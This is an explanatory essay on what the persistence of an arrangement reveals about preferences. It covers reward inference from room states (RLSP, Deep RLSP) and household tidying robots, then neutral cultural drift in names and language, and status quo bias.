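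Overestimating *T* seems harmless for vases only because Alice did care about them in these tests. If she crossed the room five times and the robot assumes ten, it calculates a ratio of about 840 instead of the correct 29. If the vase had survived by luck, the robot would be far too sure that she valued it.

### Adding the inferred reward to a task

To act, the robot needs a single reward function, and Shah and colleagues get one by addition:

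*θ*_final = *θ*_Alice + *λ* *θ*_task

Here *θ*_Alice is the reward RLSP inferred, *θ*_task is the assigned task, and *λ* sets how much the task counts. The two parts conflict because the inferred reward mostly favours keeping the room as it is, whereas people give robots tasks because they want something to change. The inferred reward also includes Alice's own errand. If she was on her way to the black door, RLSP may infer that being at the black door is good, even though she has just sent the robot to the purple one.

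The balance between the inferred reward and the task reward can be delicate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inferred reward gives 1 point for each step spent at the black door, where the robot is standing, and subtracts 3 for breaking the vase. The task gives *λ* points for each step at the purple door, and walking through the vase gets the robot there two steps sooner. If *λ* is below 1, the robot never leaves the black door. If *λ* is above 1.5, it breaks the vase, because two extra steps at the purple door are then worth more than 3 points. It does what Alice wants only if *λ* is between these values.

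Shah and colleagues tuned *λ* for every method they compared, including the penalties, so their results show how each performs with a well-chosen setting. They also tried centring the prior on the assigned task, which seems more principled than simple addition. The two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that addition was less sensitive to its settings. Shah and colleagues also point out that this prior would be wrong, because Alice has already arranged the room to suit her, so the task she assigns will differ predictably from the reward that explains the room.

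A better solution might separate the inferred reward into Alice's errand and the background conditions she respects on every errand, such as not breaking vases. The robot would add only these conditions to its own task. To tell the two apart, it would need to see the results of several different errands, by one person or several, and look for what they had in common. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about a conflict and ask what she wants, which seems safer than any fixed value of *λ*.

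Shah himself has warned against using the inferred reward as a utility function, a complete statement of what the robot should maximise. RLSP assumes Alice did roughly the best she could, apart from random slips. Without a good model of her mistakes, a robot cannot use it to learn how to do better than she did, so the robot should mostly leave things alone. If Alice hung a picture crooked and never noticed, the inferred reward gives little reason to straighten it. Shah also expects small errors in the features or in the model of the world to cause large errors in the inferred reward. He proposes using the reward only as one source of information about what people would rather a robot did not do.

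### Simulating the past backwards

Dynamic programming is no help when a world has too many states to list. In 2021, Lindner and Shah extended the inference method to simulated bodies with continuously moving joints. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts by working backwards from the observed state, rather than considering every past.

Before it can do this, the algorithm has to learn three things from recorded movement, most of it random. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers, supplies the features, so nobody has to write them by hand. Another network learns to guess the previous state from the present state and the action that led to it. A third, which the algorithm retrains as its guess about the reward changes, learns to guess what that action was. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

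1. Train a policy that does well under the current guess about the reward.
2. Simulate backwards from *s*₀ for *T* steps and add up the features along the way.
3. Simulate forwards for *T* steps from the state where the backward run ended, using the current policy, and add up the features again.
4. Change the weights by the backward total minus the forward total.

Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes broken vases. The backward run starts from an intact vase, and since vases don't mend themselves, it is intact at every earlier step too. In the forward run, the policy breaks the vase. The subtraction then lowers the reward for broken vases. When the two runs have the same features, the weights stop changing.

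Lindner and Shah start with a past of one step (*T* = 1) and gradually lengthen it to 10. They tried up to 30 steps, but small errors in the backward simulation accumulated and the results got worse. Ten steps is a very short past for an inference about persistence. The algorithm also ignores information about the starting state. In principle it could explain the observed state by inferring that nothing ever happened, though this was not a problem in the experiments.

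In the main tests, Lindner and Shah used a program they had trained on the true reward, rather than a person, as Alice. They gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states from that program's behaviour. Each state included the positions and speeds of the joints. They compared Deep RLSP with GAIL, a standard method for imitating an expert, which also received the expert's action and the state that followed. They also compared it with AverageFeatures, a much simpler method that rewards the body for resembling the observed states and ignores the past.

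The table gives the average score over three training runs with 1, 10 and 50 observed states.

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
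| Hopper, run ends if it falls | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
| Hopper, falling costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

The cheetah is a flat, two-legged body, and the hopper has one leg. The hopper's two rows differ because it learned to hop with Deep RLSP but not to stay upright. When a fall ended the run, the hopper trained with GAIL scored better because it stood still or toppled slowly.

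AverageFeatures often did as well as the full method at running and hopping, and did much better at running backward. This surprised Lindner and Shah, but a state that includes speeds already describes running fairly completely. A body that matches a cheetah's mid-stride pose and speed will run, even without information about how the cheetah reached that state.

On the pole, AverageFeatures failed completely. Deep RLSP averaged about a third of the maximum, but that average is misleading. With 10 states, the average was 335 and the standard error 333, which is what you would get if one run scored 1,000 and the other two scored almost nothing. The pole was the only task where Lindner and Shah added an expert's movements to the random ones, because under random movements alone the pole falls before the networks can learn what balance looks like.

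Simulating the past helped more when Lindner and Shah asked the algorithm to copy less familiar skills. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward in small jumps, though it sometimes fell. It needed 50 snapshots to copy a leaping gait fairly closely. AverageFeatures produced nothing that resembled either skill. Lindner and Shah judged the results by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

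In the earlier gridworlds, with the original hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had. AverageFeatures inferred from the one remaining battery that batteries should not be used up, so it let the train stop. It picked apples less effectively because it also rewarded the robot for staying near its original place. It also broke the vase, but only because the feature counted broken vases, of which there were none. If the feature had counted intact vases, AverageFeatures would probably have protected them.

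So preserving the observed state can work when the state already shows what somebody wanted, but it fails when the state is a by-product of what they wanted, as the missing battery was.

One unsuccessful experiment supports Shah's warning about utility functions. When Lindner and Shah trained new policies for much longer on the rewards inferred from the two skills, the behaviour got worse. The leaping cheetah became very erratic, and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. The inferred rewards were adequate only for policies that were weakly optimized for them.

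Deep RLSP still needed an accurate simulator. When Lindner and Shah replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting policies did not carry over to the actual environment. A household robot would need something like a simulator of the home and the people in it.

### Treating the room as a choice

A machine can also treat the observed state as something Alice chose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of human behaviour this way. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, and someone who lives in a room has, in effect, chosen its condition over the others it could have been in. Their examples include a row of shoes by the front door and a pristine carpet beside a paved path. If the carpet would show footprints, its condition suggests that people have deliberately walked around it.

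Their formula makes the probability of a state depend on the average reward of all the pasts that lead to it:

*P*(*s* | *r*) = exp(*β* × average reward of pasts ending in *s*) / (the same quantity summed over all possible states)

The number *β* measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. Jeon and colleagues note that their version is close to RLSP but not equivalent. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts, whereas their version first averages the rewards and then compares the state with its alternatives.

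If the vase's only possible states are "intact" and "broken", an indifferent Alice chooses each with probability 0.5, and even a perfectly careful Alice can't choose "intact" with a probability above 1. The ratio is therefore at most 2, however often she crossed the room, compared with 29 in the earlier calculation. The formula depends on the number of alternatives instead of the baseline loss rate, which makes it a poor measure of evidence from survival, at least in this simple form. It gives an indifferent Alice an equal chance of "choosing" an intact vase, even though she would hardly ever have left one behind.

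This approach is attractive mainly because it puts different kinds of evidence on the same scale. If the observations are independent given the reward, a robot can combine the state of a room with corrections, demonstrations and spoken instructions by multiplying their probabilities. The state of a room is often weak evidence by itself, so a robot should probably combine it with these other sources.

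### How people read physical traces

Experiments with cookie crumbs suggest that people do something like RLSP in their heads. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), 40 adults saw 23 plans of a small room, each with up to three doors, three possible destinations and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door someone had come in by and where that person was going.

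The researchers compared the answers with a model that sums over possible paths:

*p*(scene | door, goal) = Σ *p*(scene | path) × *p*(path | door, goal)

This has the same structure as the sum over pasts in RLSP. The last factor models how people walk to their goals, assuming they prefer efficient routes. The other models how walking leaves traces. The crumbs were equally likely to fall anywhere along the path, so the longer the path, the less likely they were to land on any one spot.

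The correlation between the model's answers and the participants' was 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each door, had a correlation of only 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to people's answers. In another experiment, 160 people also saw where the person had gone, or come in, on nine earlier visits. They took this into account much as the model did, with a correlation of 0.91.

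Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in their drawings matched the first group's judgments well, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that people reconstruct what happened and then infer the goal from that.

Participants did worse when they had to decide whether two piles of crumbs came from one person or two. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's (uncertainty range 0.43 to 0.91). Lopez-Brau and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to weigh one-person histories against two-person ones. RLSP avoids the problem by assuming that only one person ever acted in the room, which would be false in most homes.

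These experiments measure agreement with a model and provide little evidence about accuracy in real rooms. Participants knew from the instructions that the person had walked directly to one of three goals, which ruled out many other explanations.

In *Reading the room*, 5- to 10-year-olds looked at toys in high or low places, with or without other people who might want them, and inferred what the owners preferred. A toy on a high shelf is better evidence that its owner values it if somebody else might take it. Judging this is close to asking what would have happened to the toy without the owner's care. In a second experiment, 4- and 5-year-olds could combine the owner's preference and the presence of rivals to predict where the owner would put a toy, but they could not yet combine such facts to explain a toy's existing location. Six- and seven-year-olds could do both, as could adults. Children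 seem to learn to reason from causes to a scene before they learn to reason from a scene back to its causes. Reasoning backward was also the hard part of Deep RLSP.

People also leave objects in place as messages. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the example of a small item that marks a seat as taken. It can't physically stop anyone from sitting down, but it works because others realise that somebody put it there on purpose. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, found that people can work out such meanings without an existing convention. Their participants came from the United States and from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. A robot that found a scarf on a chair and inferred that its owner likes scarves on chairs would have misunderstood the message, even though the owner put the scarf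 there deliberately and other people left it alone.

### Household robots in 2025 and 2026

RLSP and Deep RLSP showed that the inference was possible in principle, but both depended on a simulator or a complete model of a small world. Later work has addressed separate parts of the problem in real rooms. *Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (2022) had computer models list what the person in a single snapshot had done so far. This recovers the actions but not the reward that would explain them.

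More recent tidying systems infer rules about where things belong almost directly from the arrangement of a room. In *RoboTidy* (2025), the robot scans the containers in its workspace and records which objects are in each. A language model turns this list into personal sorting rules and uses them to decide where a new object should go, without the owner having to say anything. The system doesn't need to simulate the past, and the language model supplies much general knowledge about homes that the gridworld robots lacked.

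But this method doesn't estimate where the objects would be if the owner did not care. A drawer where somebody once emptied batteries out of their pockets produces the same scan as a drawer that somebody keeps for batteries. In this respect the method resembles AverageFeatures, and it should work best where the objects are already arranged as the owner wants.

Other systems also use observations of the owner's past behaviour. The robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) uses both the current arrangement of a partly furnished scene and earlier observations of the same user putting things away. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives its agent a few recordings of past behaviour and a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple", and the agent must infer the preference that fills in the missing details. Watching someone put a cup on a shelf removes most of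 the doubt about how it got there, so these systems rely much less on guesses about the past.

*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) separates four considerations behind an arrangement: whether it is practical in the space, whether it suits the person's habits, whether it keeps related things together, and whether it fits common sense. A planner then scores possible placements on all four to decide where to put things. Separating them helps with inferring preferences because only some are particular to the owner. If a household keeps its cups in a kitchen cupboard because nearly every household does, an observer learns little about that household from finding them there.

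A robot can also decline to guess. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a tidying system with that option. If nobody ever walked past a vase, the ratio is 1, and the robot should ask the owner instead of guessing.

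## Persistence through copying without preference

A name, a recipe or a way of decorating pots can last for centuries even if nobody prefers it to the alternatives, as long as people keep copying one another. In a large population, random copying gets rid of common variants very slowly.

### The neutral copying model

The usual null model for customs comes from population genetics. It has *N* people, each with one variant of some custom, such as a way of tying a knot. In each round, *N* new people replace them. Each newcomer copies someone picked at random from the previous round or, with a small probability *μ*, invents a variant that nobody has used before. Newcomers don't compare the knots, so if 60 per cent of people tie a knot one way, a newcomer who copies has a 60 per cent chance of tying it that way too.

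Without innovation (*μ* = 0), chance eventually eliminates every variant but one, and a variant's probability of being the last one left equals its present share. This is because everyone's knot will eventually trace back to one person alive today. Each of today's people is equally likely to be that person, so a knot that 30 per cent of them use has a 30 per cent chance of taking over.

This can take a very long time. If two variants have shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the average number of rounds before one of them disappears is approximately

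*T* = −2*N* [*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

If two knots are equally common and people copy them without preference, both survive for an average of 2*N* ln 2 rounds of copying, where *N* is the size of the community. For a community of 1,000, that is about 1,390 rounds, or about 35,000 years if each round is a human generation of 25 years. Even with a 90–10 split, the average is about 650 rounds.

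So the baseline loss rate of a common custom in a large population is close to zero. Two equally common knots in a community of 1,000 will almost certainly both be in use 100 rounds later, whether or not people are attached to them. Their survival is therefore no more informative about what people value than the survival of a vase in a corner where Alice never walks.

Survival is better evidence in a small community. With 50 people and a 90–10 split, one knot disappears after about 33 rounds on average, and the chance that both last 300 rounds is less than 1 in 500. If both did last that long, something other than random copying probably kept them in use. It need not have been a preference, since the village might contain two families who never learn from each other.

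Most new variants vanish quickly. An invention that starts with one person has about a 37 per cent chance of not being copied in the next round. If innovation continues, no variant lasts forever, but at any moment a few are common and many are rare. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) gives the probability that two people picked at random have the same variant as 1/(1 + 2*Nμ*). With 1,000 people (*N*) and an average of four inventions per round (*Nμ*), that is 1 in 9. Some variants become popular in this model without being better than the rest, so popularity is also poor evidence of preference.

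### Names, pots and patents

American baby names fit the model well. In *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, Hahn and Bentley (2003) examined the 1,000 most common boys' and girls' names in each decade of the twentieth century. The proportion of names with a given frequency *v* followed a power law, *C*/*v*^*α*, with *α* between about 1.6 and 1.9. If *α* is 1.7, about 50 names are given to exactly 100 babies for every name given to exactly 1,000.

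The distribution kept roughly this shape for a hundred years, while the population grew from 76 million to 281 million and individual names came and went. Mildred was the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s and had dropped out of the top 1,000 by the 1990s. Ashley, first in the 1990s, was not on the list before the 1950s.

Hahn and Bentley simulated the copying model, adjusting the product of population size and innovation rate to fit the data. The best version closely reproduced the distributions for both sexes. They also followed 99 boys' names that first entered the list in the 1910s. Their average frequency stayed about the same while the differences between them grew, as expected from drift. Hahn and Bentley concluded that "no preference, fitness, or selection is needed" to explain the pattern.

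Bentley and colleagues extended the argument to pottery and patents. The pottery came from farming settlements along the Merzbach river in Germany, where people used 35 decorative motifs over about 400 years, starting around 5300 BC. They counted each citation of an earlier patent as an act of copying, which gave 16.5 million copies. They found power laws in all three cases, at least over part of the range, and concluded that cultural and economic choices are often "value-neutral".

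The evidence is strongest for names, where the model made a successful prediction. The 1990 census data contained 3.5 times as many different female names as male ones. From that ratio, the model predicted a difference of 0.13 between the slopes (*α*) for girls' and boys' names, and the actual difference was 0.14.

The model did worse on pottery. It predicted lower slopes in the smaller settlements, down to 0.91 in the smallest, but the observed slopes were all between 1.08 and 1.12. Bentley and colleagues suggest that potters copied from one another throughout the valley, so the settlements were effectively one population. They have some independent support, since new motifs appeared at parallel rates in two of the settlements, but they still needed the suggestion to explain why a prediction had failed.

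Patents fit the random-copying model least well. Their slopes were too steep for the researchers to reproduce in a simulation, and there were too few rarely cited patents. Bentley and colleagues attribute this to regulations that require applicants to cite relevant patents. Applicants who cite for that reason are not copying at random.

Bentley and colleagues say that the neutral model applies only to the variants people actually use, not to every variant one might imagine. "Value-neutral" therefore doesn't mean that people would accept any variant. Parents could be indifferent between Emma and Laura and still care a great deal that their daughter has a name people can pronounce. Names that no parent would accept don't appear in the data.

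A population can drift even when the people in it care about their choices. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, mention an interpretation in which every choice has its own motive, but the motives differ so much that they don't push the population in any direction. For example, one couple names a daughter after a grandmother, and another avoids the same name because of a disliked aunt. Both have strong preferences, but in the totals their choices look like chance. A neutral pattern is therefore evidence against a *shared* preference, but we can infer little from it about how much any individual cares.

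### When different processes leave the same pattern

Matching a neutral distribution does not prove that copying was neutral. Hahn and Bentley note that many mechanisms can produce a power law. Bentley and colleagues cite a 1977 result that selection in a fluctuating environment often cannot be distinguished from drift. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of this research, describes later papers that challenged the early conclusions about names and dog breeds because other statistics did not fit the neutral model.

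Missing data can make the problem worse. O'Dwyer and Kandler obtained every boys' and girls' name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013, including names that only one child ever received. They also derived a formula for how many names should appear once, twice and so on over a long period of neutral copying. The formula predicts a power law with a fixed exponent of −3/2, followed by a steep drop among the most common names. The drop begins earlier when the rate of innovation is higher.

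The full data did not fit the neutral prediction. They contained too few moderately popular names relative to names given only once, and too many very popular ones. Adding a bias against new names brought the model much closer to the data. In that version, an invented name starts at a severe disadvantage, but almost as soon as somebody copies it, it competes with established names on nearly equal terms.

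O'Dwyer and Kandler then removed rare names, as many public datasets do to protect privacy:

- When they dropped names with fewer than five bearers over the whole 70 years, the data looked neutral.
- When they dropped names with fewer than five bearers in any given year, the data looked as if parents *favoured* new names.

The same parents' choices therefore supported three different conclusions, depending on which names were left out. Hahn and Bentley's lists of the top 1,000 names omit the rare names that counted against neutrality in South Australia.

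O'Dwyer and Kandler claim that a bias against new names could explain the complete data and that neutral copying could not. They don't claim to have proved that parents have this bias. Even if parents do, an established name's survival is still weak evidence that they prefer it to another established name, because established names compete almost neutrally in the model.

Researchers still use the shape of a distribution as a clue. *Asynchronous Barter, Periodic Reconciliation* (2026), a study of trade in the ancient Indus Valley, describes exponents between 1.5 and 2 as typical of neutral copying. An exponent in that range may be consistent with neutral copying, but other processes produce similar exponents.

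### Selection and drift in English grammar

Records of change over time contain more information than a single distribution, because they show whether a variant keeps becoming more common or keeps becoming less common. *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) uses such records to look for selection, meaning any bias towards copying one form rather than another. A preference would be one source of bias, and an earlier version of the study, *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of a form that members of the population prefer.

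They took 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", from a collection of American texts published between 1810 and 2009. For each verb they calculated the share of one form in successive periods and applied the Frequency Increment Test. This test rescales every change in the share by the amount of change one would expect from drift:

*Y* = (*v*₂ − *v*₁) / √(2*v*₁(1 − *v*₁)(*t*₂ − *t*₁))

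Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the shares at times *t*₁ and *t*₂. A rise from 5 to 15 per cent scores more than twice as high as a rise from 50 to 60 per cent over the same time, because drift seldom moves a rare form so far. Under drift alone, the scores should average zero, so the test rejects drift if their average is too far from zero.

Newberry and colleagues tested whether random copying alone could explain changes in the past tense of 36 English verbs, and rejected that explanation for six. Four were moving towards the irregular form ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"). They estimate a false-discovery rate of 30 per cent, so about two of the six may be false positives. They think rhyme may explain some of the irregular forms. For example, "dove" became more common as the spread of cars made people write "drove" more often.

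The results for sentence structure were also mixed. English speakers used to say "Say they?" and "They say not", where they now say "Do they say?" and "They don't say". The test rejected drift for the spread of "do" in negative statements and commands but not in questions. Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency.

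For most of the verbs, drift was enough to explain the changes, though selection may also have contributed. Newberry and colleagues think there was probably some selection for "knit" over "knitted", but too little to distinguish from chance. A weak preference could therefore go undetected in two centuries of text.

They also found that drift was weaker for common verbs than for rare ones. Linguists already knew that common words tend to resist replacement, and some had attributed this to stronger purifying selection against new forms. Weaker drift could also explain it. A common verb behaves like a custom in a larger population, so its forms can last longer even if nobody tries to preserve them.

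### How the test depends on the time periods

Before applying the test, researchers have to group the texts into periods, or bins. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis of the 36 verbs with 13 ways of binning the texts. In most of these versions, the test still detected selection in three to seven verbs, which supports the conclusion that drift is common. But they were not always the same verbs. "Sneak" showed selection in almost every version with bins of varying length, and in none with bins of fixed length.

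Wide bins can hide selection. In ten-year bins, the regular form "burned" rises from 36 to 62 to 82 per cent over the first three decades, which looks like strong selection. In the bins that Newberry and colleagues used, the series starts at 86 per cent, after most of the change has happened. Binning can also create false signs of selection. When Karjus and colleagues simulated pure drift, the test wrongly rejected drift about 5 per cent of the time without binning, and more often when they grouped the data into fewer bins.

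Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, replaced the test with a more accurate one. They calculate how probable the whole series is with and without selection, then compare the result with 1,000 simulated series of pure drift. The evidence for selection held up best in ten verbs, four becoming irregular and six becoming regular. The ten now include "burn", but only three of the original six verbs ("light", "wake" and "smell"). The results still varied with bin size, which Guerrero Montero and colleagues attribute to the data, since some changes are harder to classify.

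Guerrero Montero and colleagues also tested the method on a change with a known cause, the Spanish spelling reforms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The method located the dates of the reforms with good accuracy without having them as input. This suggests that it can detect selection, but the example also shows that selection need not reflect preference. A writer who adopts a new spelling because of a reform may well have preferred the old one. The estimated strength of selection combines every influence that makes a form more or less common, and the researchers say that the estimate alone is not enough to separate them.

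Comparing groups of variants can help narrow down the cause. Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared 19 verbs ending in *d* or *t*, such as "bet", with 34 that do not. In the first group, regular forms like "betted" follow the general rule but repeat a consonant sound, and avoiding that repetition tended to be a greater advantage than following the rule. This is closer to evidence of what speakers find easier, though ease is not the same as a considered preference.

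### Rare names, new dogs and biblical names

Time series for names make the case for pure drift look much weaker than it did in 2003. In *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, Newberry and Plotkin (2021) estimated how a name's growth depends on how common it already is. They used the names of 245 million Americans, leaving out names rarer than 1 in 10,000 births. Names close to that limit tended to grow by 1.4 per cent a year, while names above 1 in 100 tended to decline by 1.6 per cent a year. Under neutral copying, growth would not depend on frequency, a hypothesis they rejected (*p* < 0.0001). They found similar patterns in France, Norway and the Netherlands.

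This seems to conflict with the South Australian evidence of a bias against new names, but the two studies concern different kinds of rarity. Among three million births, a name at 1 in 10,000 has 300 bearers, so it is already well established. It may be hard for an invented name to get its first imitators but easy for a slightly unusual one to gain more. Leaving out rare names can also create the false appearance of a taste for novelty, as it did in South Australia. Newberry and Plotkin checked for this bias and had uncensored counts for the Netherlands, so missing names are unlikely to explain their whole result.

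If parents avoid names that are too common, rare names are less likely to disappear than they would be under drift. The preference that protects them is for rarity. In Newberry and Plotkin's basic model, any two names with the same frequency have the same expected growth. An observer who concluded from a rare name's survival that parents loved that particular name would have detected a real preference but misidentified what it was for.

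Newberry and Plotkin found that biblical names, by contrast, did better than other names at every level of popularity, so their advantage cannot come from rarity alone. Biblical names made up nearly 40 per cent of names in the most common group and only 2 per cent in the rarest. This is much better evidence of a preference than how old the names are. It does not show what parents like about them, which could be the religious meaning, the sound, or the link to a grandfather called Joseph.

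Even a long record of which dog breeds people register can leave their motives uncertain. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) attributed changes in breed popularity mainly to drift, apart from some large shifts. Newberry and Plotkin later examined over 50 million registrations from 1926 to 2005 and found that the rarest breeds grew by an average of 16 per cent a year, while the most common slowly declined.

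A taste for new breeds would produce the same pattern as a taste for rare ones. Newberry and Plotkin simulated owners who slightly preferred each new breed to the one before, and got nearly the same relationship between a breed's frequency and its growth. The simulation also produced booms and busts like the real ones. A preference for rarity alone cannot produce these, because a breed would then grow at the same rate whenever it had the same share, whether that share was rising or falling.

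### Which data can separate preference from drift

A change can happen too fast to be explained by drift, even when its outcome is consistent with drift. *Neutral evolution* (Blythe, 2011) describes a study of how New Zealand English formed after settlers with different British and Irish dialects arrived in the nineteenth century. Under the neutral model, each pronunciation's chance of being the one that survives equals its initial share. All but two of the surviving pronunciations had started in the majority, which is well within what chance would produce. But the dialect formed in about 50 years, in a community of 100,000 or more speakers. Drift is slower in larger communities, and on any reasonable assumption about speakers' memory it would have taken far longer.

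This is why researchers increasingly want records from several dates. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* compared different kinds of data and found that change over time revealed more about how people copy than the mix of variants at one moment. It also recommends using the frequencies of all the variants, because summaries such as a diversity index or the share of the most common variant discard useful information. Geneticists also have to separate the effects of selection from drift, and *Fitness inference tested by in silico population genetics* (2025) notes that this remains technically challenging even with samples from several dates, which allow researchers to watch selection as it happens.

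Different kinds of data help with different parts of the problem:

| Data | What they can help to distinguish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at several dates | a steady push from random ups and downs | "lighted" giving way to "lit" |
| Complete counts, including rare variants | neutral copying from a bias for or against new variants | South Australian names |
| Population size and time taken | drift from changes too fast for drift | New Zealand English |
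| Groups of variants that share a property | an advantage of that property from an advantage of rarity | biblical names |

Facts from outside the copying record can also help distinguish preference from random copying. *Signatures of geography, climate and foliage on given names of baby girls* found that April was relatively most popular as a name in southern US states, where spring comes early. Autumn was most popular in northern states and in those with many deciduous trees. Random copying would not explain why the names' popularity varies with climate and foliage. The patterns also suggest what parents were responding to, which a name's growth rate cannot show.

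Even a clear departure from drift does not establish a preference. For example, custom can favour a variant because switching would be difficult. *Context congruence* describes a simpler possibility, in which people tend to reproduce whatever they learned in a similar setting, without judging it better. *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission* considers people who copy at random but only from role models of certain ages. They have no preference among the variants, but the basic model doesn't describe them because it assumes that people can copy anyone.

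A variant may also spread because of what comes with it. *Cultural linkage* shows that if people adopt traits in packages, a neutral trait can look like a useful one while the package is spreading and for some time afterwards. If apprentices copied both the clay recipe and the decoration of the potter whose pots cracked least, the decoration would spread even if nobody liked it. To detect this, a researcher would need to find potters who adopted one without the other.

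These methods need records that we lack for most old customs. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) warns that data from a single moment can be misleading when the mix of variants is still changing. It adds that archaeological and ethnographic data cannot be expected to have the time resolution needed to test models of learning against change over time, and suggests that social media may eventually provide data that do. We may know only that a pottery motif or folk custom was present at a few widely separated dates, which random copying in a large population could easily explain.

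## Persistence through defaults, habit and lock-in

An arrangement can also last because nobody gets round to changing it. A vase in a busy hallway will probably break eventually unless people are careful, but a pension contribution, once started, continues until the employee stops it. Its baseline loss rate among people who don't care about it is therefore close to zero. An employee who has thought hard about her pension and one who has forgotten about it may both keep contributing for 30 years.

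A robot using RLSP would misread such a case. The algorithm assumes that Alice chooses at every step, so it would treat five years of monthly contributions as 60 decisions in favour of the pension. She may have made only one decision, or none if her employer enrolled her.

### Keeping what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested whether people choose an option more often merely because it is the existing one. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, students imagined that a great-uncle had left them money to put into one of four investments. In other versions, much of the money was already in one of the four, and the cost of moving it was insignificant. The options were the same, but students tended to favour whichever one they had supposedly inherited.

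Across all the questions, two equations summarised the answers fairly well:

share keeping an existing option = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share switching to that option from another = 0.83 × neutral share

The neutral share is the proportion of people who pick an option when none is already in place. One way to read the equations is that 17 per cent of people keep whatever they have, and the other 83 per cent choose as if they were starting afresh. If two options are equally popular, the existing one gets about 59 per cent of choices. With four equally popular options, it gets 38.5 per cent and each of the others gets 20.5 per cent.

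On this reading, how much we learn from someone keeping an option depends on how many people would choose it afresh. If half of all people would, about 85 per cent of those who keep it would have chosen it anyway. If only a tenth would, a quarter will still keep it, but only about 40 per cent of those keepers would have chosen it. The survival of an unpopular option is therefore especially poor evidence that people prefer it. These figures assume that people who always stay put have the same tastes as everyone else, which may be false.

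Another question measured the bias in rent. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, more convenient one, with the landlord paying the moving costs. Those whose firm was in the old building would accept a rent increase worth about 10 per cent of the new rent to move to the new one. Those whose firm was in the new building wanted a reduction of about 22 per cent to move to the old one. Without bias, the two figures should have been about the same.

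Students also stuck to their own earlier choices. In one exercise they leased aircraft for an airline for two years, and changing the lease cost nothing. When the first year's forecast was bad, 62 per cent chose a large fleet, compared with 79 per cent when a bad forecast followed a good one. The second figure was higher because many had chosen a large fleet the year before and kept all or most of it. Other versions of the exercise gave weaker results, and in one the differences were slightly in the opposite direction.

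The students made hypothetical decisions for no money, and only 31 of 54 comparisons in the main questions were significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. But much of the effect held up in a replication published in 2021. Researchers asked about 600 American adults four of the questions and found clear bias in the three about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in the one about the colour of a car.

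### Habit and attachment

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether people are stuck in a habit or attached to what they have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years. One day in 1968 he ordered chicken salad, and he had eaten it ever since. They could not say whether he had grown tired of ham or the diner had run out of it. If the diner had run out, an observer could have learned little from the 26 years of ham sandwiches about whether he would prefer ham to chicken salad.

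In a 1980 advertising campaign, 100 confirmed Budweiser drinkers tasted Budweiser and a rival, Schlitz, from unmarked containers. Between 45 and 55 per cent preferred Schlitz, about what one would expect if they could not tell the beers apart, so their loyalty was poor evidence that they preferred Budweiser's taste. But the loyalty was not necessarily a mistake. Coca-Cola replaced its recipe after drinkers preferred a sweeter one in blind tests, yet when both were on sale the old version outsold the new by three to one, so its buyers evidently cared about something besides taste.

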